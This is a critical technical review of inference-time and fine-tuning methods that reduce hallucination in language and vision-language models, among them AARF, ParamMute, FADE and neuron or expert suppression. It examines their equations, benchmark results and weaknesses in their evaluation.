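An example with invented numbers shows when the intervention helps. The margin is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of its rival, so the model picks the right answer when the margin is positive. For simplicity, the example assumes that only the chosen heads and layers contribute to the margin, and that the intervention multiplies attention output by 2 and feed-forward output by 0.5.

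In the first case, the World Cup question, the prompt contains an accurate report of the final. The heads favour "Spain" by 1.0, but the feed-forward layers favour "Argentina" by 1.6. In the second case, the ultrasound question from RAGTruth, the heads have copied the wrong range, 20 to 32 weeks, and the feed-forward layers favour the right one, 24 to 30.

| Case | Attention | Feed-forward | Margin before | Margin after |
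|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory competes with the document | +1.0 | −1.6 | −0.6 (wrong) | 2.0 − 0.8 = +1.2 (right) |
| Heads copied a distractor | −0.5 | +0.9 | +0.4 (right) | −1.0 + 0.45 = −0.55 (wrong) |

If these two answers were the only options, the probability of the right answer would rise from 35 to 77 per cent in the first case and fall from 60 to 37 per cent in the second. The final normalisation in Llama models would change the size of these margins but not their sign, because it divides both logits by the same positive number.

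In general, if the chosen heads contribute $A$ to the margin and the chosen layers contribute $F$, the intervention changes the margin by

$$\Delta = (\alpha - 1)\,A - (1 - \beta)\,F$$

AARF therefore helps when the attention heads favour the right answer and the feed-forward layers oppose it, and does harm when the roles are reversed. When both favour the right answer, the answer stays right because neither scaling factor changes a sign, though how strongly the model favours it depends on the sizes of the two contributions.

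The gate should stay off in the second case because the model is about to answer correctly, but both parts of the hallucination score make it more likely to switch on. The parametric knowledge score rises because it counts any large change made by the feed-forward layers, even one that moves the prediction from the wrong range to the right one. The context score falls because the heads are attending to words that differ from the token the model is about to produce. The detector may therefore flag tokens where the feed-forward layers have corrected a copying error.

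The published results don't show how common such tokens are. Sun and colleagues examined only hallucinated responses when they checked which passages the heads attended to, so the check doesn't cover correct answers that the model reached despite its copying heads.

### Results against the unmodified models

Sun and colleagues tested AARF on the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B. Each model answered 450 prompts from RAGTruth and 100 from Dolly (AC) with and without AARF, and GPT-4o chose the more truthful answer based on the documents. The measure is therefore closer to contextual faithfulness than to factuality.

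Shi and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with the same models, datasets and judge while evaluating their own method. They label the older method "ReDeEP", but ReDeEP only detects hallucinations, so the answers presumably came from AARF. The table shows how many examples AARF won, tied and lost against the unmodified model.

| Dataset and model | Sun and colleagues: win / tie / loss | Shi and colleagues: win / tie / loss |
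|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, Llama 2 7B | 155 / 185 / 110 | 163 / 183 / 104 |
| RAGTruth, Llama 2 13B | 160 / 178 / 112 | 167 / 170 / 113 |
| RAGTruth, Llama 3 8B | 170 / 183 / 97 | about 175 / about 175 / 101 |
| Dolly (AC), Llama 2 7B | 28 / 54 / 18 | 25 / 64 / 11 |
| Dolly (AC), Llama 2 13B | 30 / 57 / 13 | 33 / 47 / 20 |
| Dolly (AC), Llama 3 8B | 19 / 66 / 15 | 30 / 51 / 19 |

AARF won more often than it lost in all twelve comparisons. In the original test on RAGTruth, it won on 34 to 38 per cent of the examples and lost on 22 to 25 per cent. Excluding ties, gaps this large would each arise less than 1 per cent of the time if both answers were equally likely to win. A team promoting a rival method found much the same advantage, which adds some support, although a rerun with the same judge would repeat any bias the judge has.

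The evidence from Dolly (AC) is weaker because the dataset is small. A gap as large as the 19 wins to 15 losses for Llama 3 8B in the original test would arise by chance more than half the time. In that case, the detector's best setting used only one head and one feed-forward layer, so AARF may have changed very little. By the usual 5 per cent standard, the only clear results on Dolly (AC) were for Llama 2 13B in the original test and Llama 2 7B in the rerun.

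GPT-4o judged that AARF made about two RAGTruth answers worse for every three it improved. Some of the worse verdicts may be random choices between answers of similar quality, but the second worked case shows how AARF could also cause real errors. Sun and colleagues say only that AARF can reduce hallucinations "to a certain extent".

Ties were common even though the instructions to GPT-4o discouraged them. A likely reason is that many pairs of answers were identical. Sun and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token. AARF therefore gives the same answer as the unmodified model if the gate never switches on or if the scaling never changes which token is most probable. They didn't report how often the gate switched on, which would have shown whether AARF's gains came from a few targeted changes or from rewriting most answers.

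### How far to trust the judge

A later version of the judging prompt removes that hint by calling the two answers A and B instead of naming the methods, but AARF's answer is still always A. If GPT-4o tends to prefer the first of two answers, every comparison is biased in AARF's favour. Swapping the order for half the examples would have removed the problem.

Three published examples, all from Llama 2 7B on RAGTruth, also give reason to doubt GPT-4o's verdicts. GPT-4o preferred AARF's answer in each, but these answers look worse than that preference suggests when compared with the source documents.

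One example that is supposed to show AARF assigning content to the correct passage shows it citing the wrong one. The model had to explain how to boil potatoes for easy peeling, using three numbered passages. With AARF, it recommended a drill, a toilet brush, a bucket and a hose and cited passage 3, but these tools appear in passage 1. Without AARF, it correctly cited passage 3 for scoring, boiling and cooling the potatoes. In both answers, the model also invented a reason to peel the potatoes straight after cooking.

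Another prompt asked for a summary of an opinion article about Aaron Hernandez, an American football player convicted of murder. The unmodified model added that the jury had deliberated for less than a day, which the article doesn't mention. AARF's summary left this out but contradicted the article on another point. It said the case showed a need for more thorough vetting of players, whereas the article says that the league mostly does "a great job vetting its players".

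The last example was a description of a sandwich shop, based on structured data and customer reviews. Both answers called the atmosphere casual, although the data marks "casual" as false. GPT-4o still praised AARF's answer for describing the atmosphere accurately. It preferred that answer mainly because it covered more of the reviews, so a reader could easily mistake a judgement about completeness for one about truth.

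Three examples are too few to estimate how often GPT-4o erred across all 450, but these were chosen to display AARF's strengths. Shi and colleagues compared their own method with AARF, and their published evaluation notes show a similar weakness. In one case the two answers contained the same facts, and the evaluator preferred the one that put quotation marks around the name "Optimus".

Sun and colleagues used annotators for their detection experiments, but for AARF they report only GPT-4o's choices, so there is no hallucination rate with or without it. Human labels would be more convincing. They also report no scores for completeness, fluency or general ability, and their claim that AARF does not affect coherence or writing quality rests on the same three examples.

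### Which half does the work?

Sun and colleagues tested the context score and the parametric knowledge score separately for detecting hallucinations, but they did not test raising attention and lowering feed-forward output separately for reducing them. On RAGTruth, the context score alone ranked a hallucinated response above a truthful one 72 per cent of the time in Llama 2 7B, 80 per cent in Llama 2 13B and 73 per cent in Llama 3 8B. Adding the parametric knowledge score raised these figures by only one or two percentage points.

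This doesn't show which half of AARF reduces hallucination, because a score can be a poor detector even if the layer behind it is a good place to intervene. The combined result doesn't show it either, as the worked example illustrates. In the first case, either change alone would correct the answer, since doubling attention would give a margin of +0.4 and halving the feed-forward output would give +0.2. In the second case, either change alone would make the answer wrong, with margins of −0.1 and −0.05.

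Separating the effects of the two changes would require at least four versions of each model: unmodified, with stronger heads only, with weaker feed-forward layers only, and with both. A fifth version that scaled randomly chosen heads and layers would show whether the selection matters, since almost any disturbance of a model improves some answers and worsens others. Without these comparisons, AARF's results are evidence for the gate, heads and layers used together, but don't show that the combination is better than either change alone.

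## Lowering feed-forward output alone

Sun and colleagues never tested AARF's two changes separately, but other researchers have weakened feed-forward layers without changing attention. Huang and colleagues did this in text models with a method called ParamMute, and Guo, Tang and colleagues (2026) did it in vision-language models in *FADE*. Both groups wanted answers that agree better with the supplied document or image.

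### How ParamMute chooses its layers

ParamMute starts by counting active neurons. A "neuron" here is one of the key-value pairs in a feed-forward layer, and it counts as active when its coefficient $m_u$ is above zero. The activation ratio of layer $l$ is the share of its $d_m$ neurons that are active at a given token:

$$R^l(x) = \frac{1}{d_m} \sum_{u=1}^{d_m} \mathbb{1}\left[m_u^l > 0\right]$$

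Huang and colleagues average this ratio over the tokens of each answer, then subtract the mean for faithful answers from the mean for unfaithful ones:

$$\Delta R^l = \mathbb{E}_{\text{unfaithful}}\left[R^l\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{faithful}}\left[R^l\right]$$

They selected the layers with the largest gap and multiplied their activations by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. After trying several settings, they chose eight layers and $\lambda = 0$, so Llama 3 8B runs without a quarter of its 32 feed-forward layers. There is no gate, so the layers stay off at every token.

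In Llama 3 8B, most layers were about equally active in both groups of answers, except for some after the middle of the network, which had more active neurons in unfaithful answers. Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B showed the same pattern, typically between 60 and 85 per cent of the way through the network. Sun and colleagues found problems in roughly the same region using a different measure.

The ratio is a crude measure of how much a layer contributes, because a neuron with a coefficient of 0.01 counts as much as one with a coefficient of 10. In Llama's feed-forward layers, neurons can also have negative coefficients, and these neurons change the output but aren't counted as active.

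### A benchmark where the memorised answer is wrong

The faithful and unfaithful answers came from CoFaithfulQA, a benchmark that Huang and colleagues built from six question-answering datasets (HotpotQA, NewsQA, Natural Questions, SearchQA, SQuAD and TriviaQA). They built it in three steps:

1. They asked the model each question five times without a document, and kept the question only if the same answer came up at least three times. They treated that answer as what the model had memorised.
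2. GPT-4o and another large model, GLM-4-plus, compared the memorised answer with the document and the reference answer. A question went into the "unfaithful" subset only if both models found a conflict.
3. Six annotators checked a sample of 900 questions. They agreed with the two models about 90 per cent of the time.

The unfaithful subset contains 8 to 24 per cent of the questions in each dataset, or 8,155 questions in total. One table lists 572 questions from Natural Questions instead of 1,409, which would make the total 7,318. All the main tests use this subset, and the prompt always includes a document that contains the answer.

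Earlier benchmarks often created conflicts with the model's memory by editing false statements into documents. CoFaithfulQA uses real documents and real memory errors, which is closer to how people use retrieval. But it tests only questions where the document is right and the model's memory is wrong, so it cannot show what suppression does when the memory is right. It also selects for errors that the model is more likely to repeat after seeing the document. When an answer came up only once in five attempts, the model repeated it about 3 per cent of the time after seeing the document, and the rate rose as the answers became more consistent.

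The labels create a problem for the choice of layers because they only record whether the model's memory was correct. The model gave both the "faithful" and the "unfaithful" answers from memory, without seeing a document. Higher activation in the unfaithful group may therefore reflect faulty or uncertain recall rather than a preference for memory over a supplied document. Huang and colleagues may have fed the answers back through the model with the documents before measuring activation, but their description does not make this clear.

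They also tested for a causal effect by switching off the selected layers and measuring the loss on each group of answers. The loss on unfaithful answers rose, so the model became less likely to produce them. The effect on faithful answers is unclear, because the appendix describes it once as a fall in the loss and once as a mild rise. A rise would mean that the layers also support correct answers.

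### Training after suppression

ParamMute doesn't stop at switching off layers. Huang and colleagues then train the suppressed model on 32,580 questions drawn from the training sets of the same six datasets. They use LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights, and minimise the sum of two losses in equal proportions:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = -\log P(y^* \mid q, c)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = \max\left(0,\; \gamma - \log P(y^* \mid q, c) + \log P(y^* \mid q)\right)$$

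Here $q$ is the question, $c$ the document and $y^*$ the correct answer. The first loss rewards the model for giving the correct answer when it has the document. The second is zero only if the document raises the log-probability of that answer by at least $\gamma$, which grows from 1 to 5 during training. At $\gamma = 5$, the answer must be about 148 times as likely with the document as without it. A model can meet this condition by making better use of the document, but also by getting worse at answering without it.

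ParamMute's main results come from a model trained for about two passes on questions very similar to the test questions, with the layers already off, so the method as published is not purely an inference-time one.

### What suppression adds to training

Removing one part of a method at a time, called an ablation, gives some idea of how much each part contributes. The scores below are means over the six test subsets. Higher context recall (ConR) and lower memory recall (MemR) are better.

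| Version of Llama 3 8B | ConR | MemR |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 63.37 | 10.89 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on documents and answers | 67.79 | 6.84 |
| ParamMute's training without suppression | 69.47 | 7.01 |
| ParamMute "without adaptation" | 68.57 | 6.32 |
| Full ParamMute | 69.54 | 6.18 |

ParamMute raised context recall by 6.17 points and lowered memory recall by 4.71 points. Training without suppression accounted for 6.10 points of the increase and 3.88 points of the reduction. Adding suppression to the trained model raised context recall by only 0.07 points and lowered memory recall by another 0.83 points, or about one question in 120. Huang and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary between training runs, so even the 0.83-point reduction is uncertain.

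If the version "without adaptation" had no training at all, however, suppression alone raised context recall by 5.20 points and lowered memory recall by 4.57, nearly as much as the full method. A figure caption describes this version as suppression only, but the appendix doesn't specify what training it kept, and its scores are close to those of ordinary fine-tuning. It would also be surprising if a model that had just lost a quarter of its feed-forward layers used documents so much better without any training to adjust. In the full method, the missing layers cause a large loss of ability on tasks that have no document.

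Another experiment in the appendix used the original Llama 3 8B with no fine-tuning, so fine-tuning could not have affected the result. Stronger suppression steadily lowered both memory recall and the memorisation ratio, which is good evidence that the selected layers help to produce memorised answers. But the paper doesn't report context recall for this experiment, and both measures can fall when a model gives more answers that match neither the context nor the model's memory.

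Huang and colleagues also tried switching off other parts of the network, with the same training each time.

| What they switched off | ConR | MemR | Memorisation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.47 | 7.01 | 9.34 |
| The eight selected feed-forward layers | 69.54 | 6.18 | 8.34 |
| Attention in the same eight layers | 68.35 | 6.81 | 9.23 |
| Attention and feed-forward output in those layers | 62.52 | 6.03 | 8.92 |
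| The most influential single weights in the selected feed-forward layers | 68.71 | 6.67 | 8.85 |
| Feed-forward layers at the bottom of the network | 62.29 | 7.15 | 10.38 |
| Feed-forward layers in the middle | 67.11 | 6.85 | 9.43 |
| Randomly chosen feed-forward layers | 67.65 | 7.20 | 9.84 |

The choice of layers matters. Removing random feed-forward layers lowered context recall by 1.82 points and did not reduce memorised answers, and removing the bottom ones lowered recall by more than seven points. The eight selected layers were the only ones whose removal did not lower context recall.

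The case for targeting feed-forward layers rather than attention is weaker. Removing attention from the same eight layers lowered context recall by only 1.12 points, so the trained model could do without most of what either component supplied there. This fits Csordás and colleagues' finding that skipping a layer in the second half of a network barely affects later computation. Every version was trained after the removal, so removing these components from a finished model may have a different effect.

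Removing whole layers gave a better (lower) memorisation ratio than training alone, 8.92 compared with 9.34, even though the model gave the document's answer almost seven points less often.

Results varied across datasets. On TriviaQA, the model with full ParamMute gave fewer memorised answers (memory recall fell from 11.47 to 6.91), but also slightly fewer answers from the document (context recall fell from 61.80 to 60.89). When the prompt contained two retrieved passages in addition to the right one, ParamMute's mean context recall was 71.1, compared with 68.7 for ordinary fine-tuning and 60.6 for the untreated model. That lead over fine-tuning is larger than in the main test, but it reflects the second loss as well as suppression.

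ParamMute's largest gain was on ConFiQA, a benchmark whose documents contain deliberately false statements. Mean context recall rose from 22.5 to 69.8. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 67.1 without suppression, and KAFT, which fine-tunes on a mixture of true and false documents, reached 71.0. A higher score on this benchmark also means that the model repeats more of the false statements.

Memorised answers survived even with the eight layers off. When Huang and colleagues examined 50 of ParamMute's errors, 11 were memorised answers, mostly dates, numbers and names. In 8 of those 11 cases the model gave the same wrong answer in all five repeated attempts. Some of the knowledge must be stored or passed on elsewhere in the network. (Another 34 of the 50 "errors" were partly correct answers or mistakes in the annotation, so the true context recall is probably higher than the reported one.)

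### FADE weakens a single layer

FADE, short for "FFN Attenuation for Decoding", needs no training, which makes it a cleaner test of suppression. It changes the second update equation in a chosen layer to

$$x^{l} = x^{\text{mid},l} + (1 - \alpha)\,\text{FFN}^{l}\left(x^{\text{mid},l}\right)$$

In this formula $\alpha$ is the fraction of the output that FADE removes, so $1 - \alpha$ corresponds to AARF's $\beta$. For yes/no questions about images, Guo and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.6$ in layer 18 of LLaVA-1.5 7B. This reduces the output of one of the model's 32 feed-forward layers to 40 per cent of its normal size at every token, while the rest of the network runs as usual. The extra computation is negligible.

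They chose the layer after studying 50 questions from the adversarial part of POPE, which asks about absent objects that often appear together with the ones in the picture. LLaVA answered 40 correctly and 10 incorrectly. Guo and colleagues applied the logit lens before and after every attention and feed-forward block, and recorded how far each block moved the prediction towards the right answer and away from the wrong one:

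$$C^l = \Delta^l(t_{\text{right}}) - \Delta^l(t_{\text{wrong}})$$

Here $\Delta^l(t)$ is the change in the logit of token $t$ across the block. A positive $C^l$ means the block favoured the right answer.

| Component | Correct answers (40) | Wrong answers (10) |
|---|---|---|
| All attention blocks | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| All feed-forward layers | +1.7 | −2.0 |
| Feed-forward layers 16 to 22 | +8.4 | −3.5 |
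| Feed-forward layer 18 | +6.0 | −2.4 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that attention reliably gathers evidence from the image, while feed-forward layers 16 to 22 add "language priors", associations learned from text between things that usually appear together. For example, a picture of a ski slope might lead the model to predict a dog. By contrast, they read Sun and colleagues as showing that attention also fails in retrieval-augmented generation, where a method has to correct both components.

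The numbers don't establish that explanation. The final margin between the two answers is the sum of the contributions from the initial embedding and all the blocks. If an answer is wrong, some block must have pushed towards it. Any layer with a large influence on the decision will therefore look helpful on average over correct answers and harmful on average over wrong ones, whatever information it uses. A better test for a language prior would be to remove the image and see whether the push remains. The average for wrong answers also rests on only ten examples, with no indication of how much they varied.

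Weakening layers 16 to 22 also reduces support for all the answers the model gets right. In the table, these layers supported correct answers more strongly than they opposed the right answer when the model was wrong, and correct answers were four times as common as wrong ones.

If the contributions simply add up, removing 60 per cent of layer 18's output would lower the margin of an average correct answer by 3.6, from 2.9 to −0.7, and raise that of an average wrong answer by 1.4, from −1.2 to +0.2. Both would flip, and since most answers start out correct, accuracy would fall sharply.

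Nothing like this happened. Accuracy on the adversarial questions about MSCOCO photographs barely changed, from 85.1 to 85.2 per cent. The rest of the network must compensate for most of the change. Some of this compensation may come from the feed-forward layers outside the 16-to-22 band, which contributed −6.7 to correct answers, almost cancelling the band's support. If some of those layers counteract a strong contribution from layer 18, they would counteract a weaker one less. AARF's effects are hard to predict for the same reason, since direct contributions don't show how the running model will respond to a change.

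### FADE's results on POPE

Guo and colleagues tested three older models on all of POPE. The benchmark uses images from three sources and selects the absent objects at random, from the most common objects, or adversarially. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with ordinary greedy decoding.

| Model and images | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, MSCOCO | +0.7 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
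| LLaVA-1.5 7B, A-OKVQA | +0.2 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, GQA | +0.5 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 7B, MSCOCO | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 7B, A-OKVQA | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 7B, GQA | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| InstructBLIP 7B, MSCOCO | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| InstructBLIP 7B, A-OKVQA | +0.3 | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| InstructBLIP 7B, GQA | 0.0 | +0.7 | +0.5 |

Accuracy rose in 15 of the 27 comparisons, fell in 11 and stayed the same in one. The average change was less than a tenth of a percentage point. These results may make FADE look better than it is, because Guo and colleagues chose the layer and strength by comparing scores on POPE itself.

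Guo and colleagues emphasise a different score, F1, which combines the share of present objects that the model recognises with the share of its "yes" answers that are right. FADE raised LLaVA's average F1 from 85.97 to 86.31. But F1 can rise while accuracy falls if a model answers "yes" more often, and this happened in one of the results they single out as a success. On adversarial questions about GQA images, LLaVA's F1 rose from 82.3 to 82.5 while its accuracy fell from 81.5 to 81.1 per cent.

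Half of POPE's questions are about absent objects, so the error rates can be calculated from these two scores. The share of absent objects that LLaVA wrongly identified as present rose from about 23 to 27 per cent, and from about 27 to 31 per cent on A-OKVQA images. But LLaVA missed fewer of the objects that were present.

The language-prior explanation predicts the opposite. If layer 18 made the model expect dogs on ski slopes, weakening it should have reduced claims about absent dogs, especially in the adversarial questions. In these two sets of questions, FADE instead increased hallucination, in the ordinary sense of the word, while improving recognition.

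### FADE on newer models

The older models in that test are weak by current standards, so the results on three newer models are more relevant. CHAIR here is the percentage of captions that mention at least one object that isn't in the image. HalBench also tests for visual hallucination, and higher scores are better.

| Model | POPE, mean F1 | CHAIR | HalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 90.9 → 90.9 | 29.2 → 31.0 | 50.3 → 48.3 |
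| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 87.7 → 87.8 | 36.6 → 36.6 | 55.9 → 55.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.9 → 90.0 | 57.4 → 55.8 | 56.8 → 57.2 |

The caption test used 500 images, so the change on InternVL3 amounts to nine more captions with a hallucinated object, and the change on Qwen3-VL to eight fewer. Differences this small could easily be chance. FADE reduced caption hallucination more clearly on the older models, though their captions also mentioned fewer of the objects in the images.

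Guo and colleagues suggest that stronger models have better language priors, which leaves less for such methods to correct. That may be part of the reason, but Qwen3-VL still had plenty of errors to fix, with a hallucinated object in more than half of its captions. Visual contrastive decoding, which compares the model's predictions for the original image with those for a distorted copy, reduced this to 26.6 per cent. Some of that drop may come from captions mentioning fewer objects, since Guo and colleagues don't report how many real objects the captions covered in these tests.

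### Suppressing individual neurons

Feed-forward layers store more than facts, so switching off whole layers is imprecise. Huang and colleagues suggest targeting single neurons instead. There is some reason to think this could work. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to recognise statements that the context doesn't support, and traced its signal to a small part of the activity in late feed-forward layers of Gemma 2 models. They could also change how often a model hallucinated by moving its residual stream along the classifier's direction, but this is different from weakening the neurons.

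*H-Neurons* (2025) looks directly for the neurons responsible for hallucination. It measures the size of each neuron's output relative to its whole layer's output while the model answers trivia questions. It then trains a linear classifier on these measurements to tell correct answers from hallucinated ones, and labels every neuron with a positive weight a "hallucination neuron".

Two later studies tested whether suppressing such neurons reduces hallucination, with different results. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 3B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 200 new questions from each subject area. The selected neurons made up less than 0.1 per cent of all feed-forward neurons. Setting them to zero raised the hallucination rate by 0.19 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The study concludes that these neurons are good markers of hallucination,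 but are too small a group to control it because many other neurons contribute.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), by contrast, reports that suppressing the neurons its classifier picked changed accuracy more than suppressing random neurons did. It also found that the classifier picks a few representatives from large groups of neurons that tend to be active together, and that no neuron was picked for all three datasets. A different fit could therefore have produced a different list that worked about as well. The two studies disagree about whether suppression has an effect, but both suggest that the information is spread over many neurons, which would help explain why ParamMute had to act on whole layers.

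Suppression that improves factuality can also damage faithfulness. *LANCET* (2026) reports this effect in TruthX, an earlier method that edits a model's internal states to make it more truthful. It attributes the damage to suppressing too much activity at once and proposes blocking selected connections between neurons instead. Suppressing neurons chosen using trivia questions without documents could also reduce faithfulness in retrieval-augmented generation, where the model needs its feed-forward layers to process the retrieved text.

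Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Activation Cancellation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Models*, describe their method as neuron-level suppression too, but their "neurons" are single coordinates of the residual stream. Each coordinate carries a mixture of what attention and feed-forward layers have written there, so the method doesn't isolate feed-forward output. It has a gate and works in four steps:

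1. Before generation, a classifier learns to recognise hallucinated answers from the residual stream at each layer. The best layer lies near the middle of the network.
2. The method picks the 50 coordinates that the classifier associates most strongly with hallucination, and finds a normal upper level $b_j$ for each, the 80th percentile among truthful examples.
3. At each generated token, the classifier estimates the probability $c$ that the current state belongs to a hallucination. If $c$ is 0.45 or less, nothing changes.
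4. Otherwise the method removes part of whatever exceeds the normal level:

$$h'_j = h_j - 0.9\,c\,\max(h_j - b_j,\; 0)$$

For example, if a coordinate is 3, its normal level is 2 and $c$ is 0.8, the new value is 2.28. Unlike ParamMute and FADE, this method lowers only unusually high values.

The results are less impressive than the design. Yocam and colleagues measured factuality with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On 150 test examples, they report accuracy gains of 2.0 percentage points for OPT-125M, or three more correct, and 0.7 points for both Phi-3-mini and Llama 3 8B, or one more correct each. They describe the measure as classification accuracy, so it seems to show how well the classifier sorts examples rather than how well the model answers questions. The reported hallucination rate rose in two of the three models, from 71 to 79 per cent in OPT-125M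 and from 81 to 86 per cent in Llama 3 8B.

A separate test on 100 questions checked whether the models gave the true answer a higher probability than the false ones. Llama 3 8B improved from 29 to 33 correct, while OPT-125M fell from 24 to 23 and Phi-3-mini from 29 to 28. Yocam and colleagues set aside the two declines because those models started too close to chance. But Llama 3 8B started from the same score as Phi-3-mini, so its gain deserves the same caution. DoLa, an older method that compares the predictions of early and late layers, raised Llama 3 8B's score by eight questions in the same test.

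### Mixture-of-experts models

ParamMute and FADE both assume that every token passes through the same feed-forward layers. Many recent large models use a mixture of experts instead. They split a feed-forward layer into several smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Some designs also have shared experts, which process every token. In principle, an expert is a natural unit to suppress, larger than a neuron but smaller than a layer.

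Fang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Injection Exists in MoE?*, used the logit lens to track how the prediction develops from layer to layer in four of these models. In LLaMA-MoE and Mixtral, which have no shared experts, the prediction changed sharply in the last layers, much as Sun and colleagues describe for ordinary models. In DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen-MoE, which have shared experts, the intermediate predictions stayed close to the final one throughout. A method that relies on detecting large late changes, as AARF does, may therefore detect little to act on in models with shared experts.

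Fang and colleagues asked each question twice, once normally and once with an instruction designed to produce false answers, and kept the questions where the model was right the first time and wrong the second. All four models chose experts differently in the two cases, most of all in the higher layers. This may be weak evidence about hallucination, because a model that follows an instruction to give false answers isn't making a mistake. The instruction itself could also have changed which experts the model used.

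Their method groups the experts of the last layer by how similar their predictions are, picks the group that looks most reliable, and subtracts the predictions of the others rather than lowering their output. Before the subtraction, it hides the most important words of the prompt from the less reliable experts so that they make worse mistakes. Accuracy was higher than with greedy decoding in all 12 tests on LLaMA-MoE and Qwen-MoE, by 0.5 to 25.7 percentage points. The tests cover general knowledge, common sense and mathematics without supplied documents, so they don't measure contextual faithfulness.

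In one ablation, Fang and colleagues sorted the experts by the router's weights instead of by their predictions, and most of the gain often disappeared. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short texts, Qwen-MoE scored 77.5 per cent with the full method but 57.3 with this sorting, slightly below the 58.3 it reached with greedy decoding. The router's weights are evidently a poor guide to which experts to trust, so a method that suppresses experts directly would need some other way to choose them.

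## Choosing where, when and how strongly to intervene

These methods require choosing which heads or layers to change, at which tokens, and by what factor. The choices depend on each other. A factor that is harmless in one layer may ruin the text when applied to thirty, and a strong intervention does less damage when limited to the tokens where it is needed.

### AARF's settings

Sun and colleagues tuned AARF separately for each dataset and got quite different values. The last three rows give the number of heads and feed-forward layers in the token-level detector, and AARF probably uses the same numbers.

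| Setting | RAGTruth | Dolly (AC) |
|---|---|---|
| Factor for copying heads | 5 | 2 |
| Factor for feed-forward layers | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Threshold $\tau$ | 0.4 (Llama 2), 0 (Llama 3) | 0.6 |
| Heads and layers, Llama 2 7B | 1 and 10 | 4 and 3 |
| Heads and layers, Llama 2 13B | 2 and 17 | 4 and 5 |
| Heads and layers, Llama 3 8B | 3 and 30 | 1 and 1 |

These factors multiply the strength of the chosen heads relative to the chosen feed-forward layers by 25 on RAGTruth and by 4 on Dolly (AC). The two datasets have much in common, so it is not obvious why RAGTruth should need an adjustment about six times as large.

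For RAGTruth, Sun and colleagues picked the values on a validation set, which is labelled data kept separate from the test set. For Dolly (AC), they used twofold validation, which normally means tuning on each half of the data and testing on the other. The two halves could have led to different values, but they report one set of values for all three models. They don't name the score they tuned the values to maximise.

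The thresholds can't be compared across models, because the hallucination score adds up different numbers of heads and layers in each model, with different weights. A threshold of 0 for Llama 3 doesn't necessarily mean its gate switches on more often than Llama 2's does at 0.4.

Anyone who wants to use AARF on their own documents will have no labels to tune on. The RAGTruth factors might be far too strong, and a threshold tuned elsewhere might flag nearly every token or none. A partial remedy that needs no labels is to set the threshold so that the gate flags a fixed share of tokens, but these may not be the right ones. Checking some answers by hand is probably unavoidable, and the Dolly (AC) results suggest that 100 are too few, since most of AARF's gains there were small enough to be due to chance.

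Sun and colleagues also published no sweep (a series of runs that varies one setting while the others stay fixed), so we can't tell from their results whether factors of 4 and 0.3 would have worked just as well or much worse. Sweeps do exist for feed-forward suppression alone.

### How many layers to suppress, and how far

Huang and colleagues varied the number of feed-forward layers that ParamMute switches off in Llama 3 8B from 1 to 15. Memorised answers became steadily rarer as the number grew. Agreement with the document held up at first but dropped sharply at ten layers, only two more than the eight they chose. They attribute the drop to damage to functions other than storing knowledge.

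In a second sweep, which varied the suppression factor, context recall and memory recall both improved as the factor fell to zero. But the models in both sweeps were trained with the layers suppressed, so neither result is a safe guide for a model trained without suppression.

Huang and colleagues' loss test on the original Llama 3 8B is more useful here because they repeated it with six factors between 0 and 1.25. Unfaithful answers became steadily less likely as the factor fell, and were more likely than normal at 1.25. This graded response in both directions is better causal evidence than a single comparison between on and off. However, the test doesn't show how far to lower the factor, because it scored existing answers rather than text the model generated.

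FADE has the most detailed sweeps. Guo and colleagues settled on a different setting for LLaVA-1.5 7B on each test. MME consists of yes/no questions about images, on subjects ranging from counting to landmarks.

| Test | Layer | Output removed | Untreated | With FADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE, mean F1 (higher is better) | 18 | 60% | 86.0 | 86.3 |
| CHAIR, captions with an absent object (lower is better) | 20 | 100% | 49.8% | 46.6% |
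| MME perception score (higher is better) | 17 | 2% | 1,505.7 | 1,519.0 |

No single setting works for POPE, MME and captioning. Removing half of layer 18's output, which is close to the best setting for POPE, lowered the MME score by 74 points. Removing all of it raised the share of captions with an absent object to 54.0 per cent. Removing any one layer from 11 to 19 made the captions worse than the unmodified model's. The worst was layer 16, at 60.0 per cent, although it belongs to the band that Guo and colleagues identify as the source of language priors. In layer 20, removing 10 to 40 per cent of the output slightly increased hallucination, and only larger cuts reduced it.

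The intervention used for MME is very weak. It removes 2 per cent of one layer's output, which can only change answers that were already almost tied. MME's counting and position tests have 60 questions each, and one changed answer can add five points, so FADE's ten-point gain on the two tests may come from two questions. The same cut raised the score by 13 points when applied to layer 17, but by less than one point in layers 16 and 18.

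The layer sweep on POPE is just as erratic. With half the output removed, four of the seven layers in the supposed critical band (layers 16 to 22) scored below the untreated model, including both neighbours of layer 18. Layer 14, outside the band, scored 86.20, almost the same as layer 18's 86.22. Layer 17 had the lowest average but the highest score on A-OKVQA images. Neighbouring layers should behave alike if language priors enter in this band, so these results look more like random variation around a very small effect.

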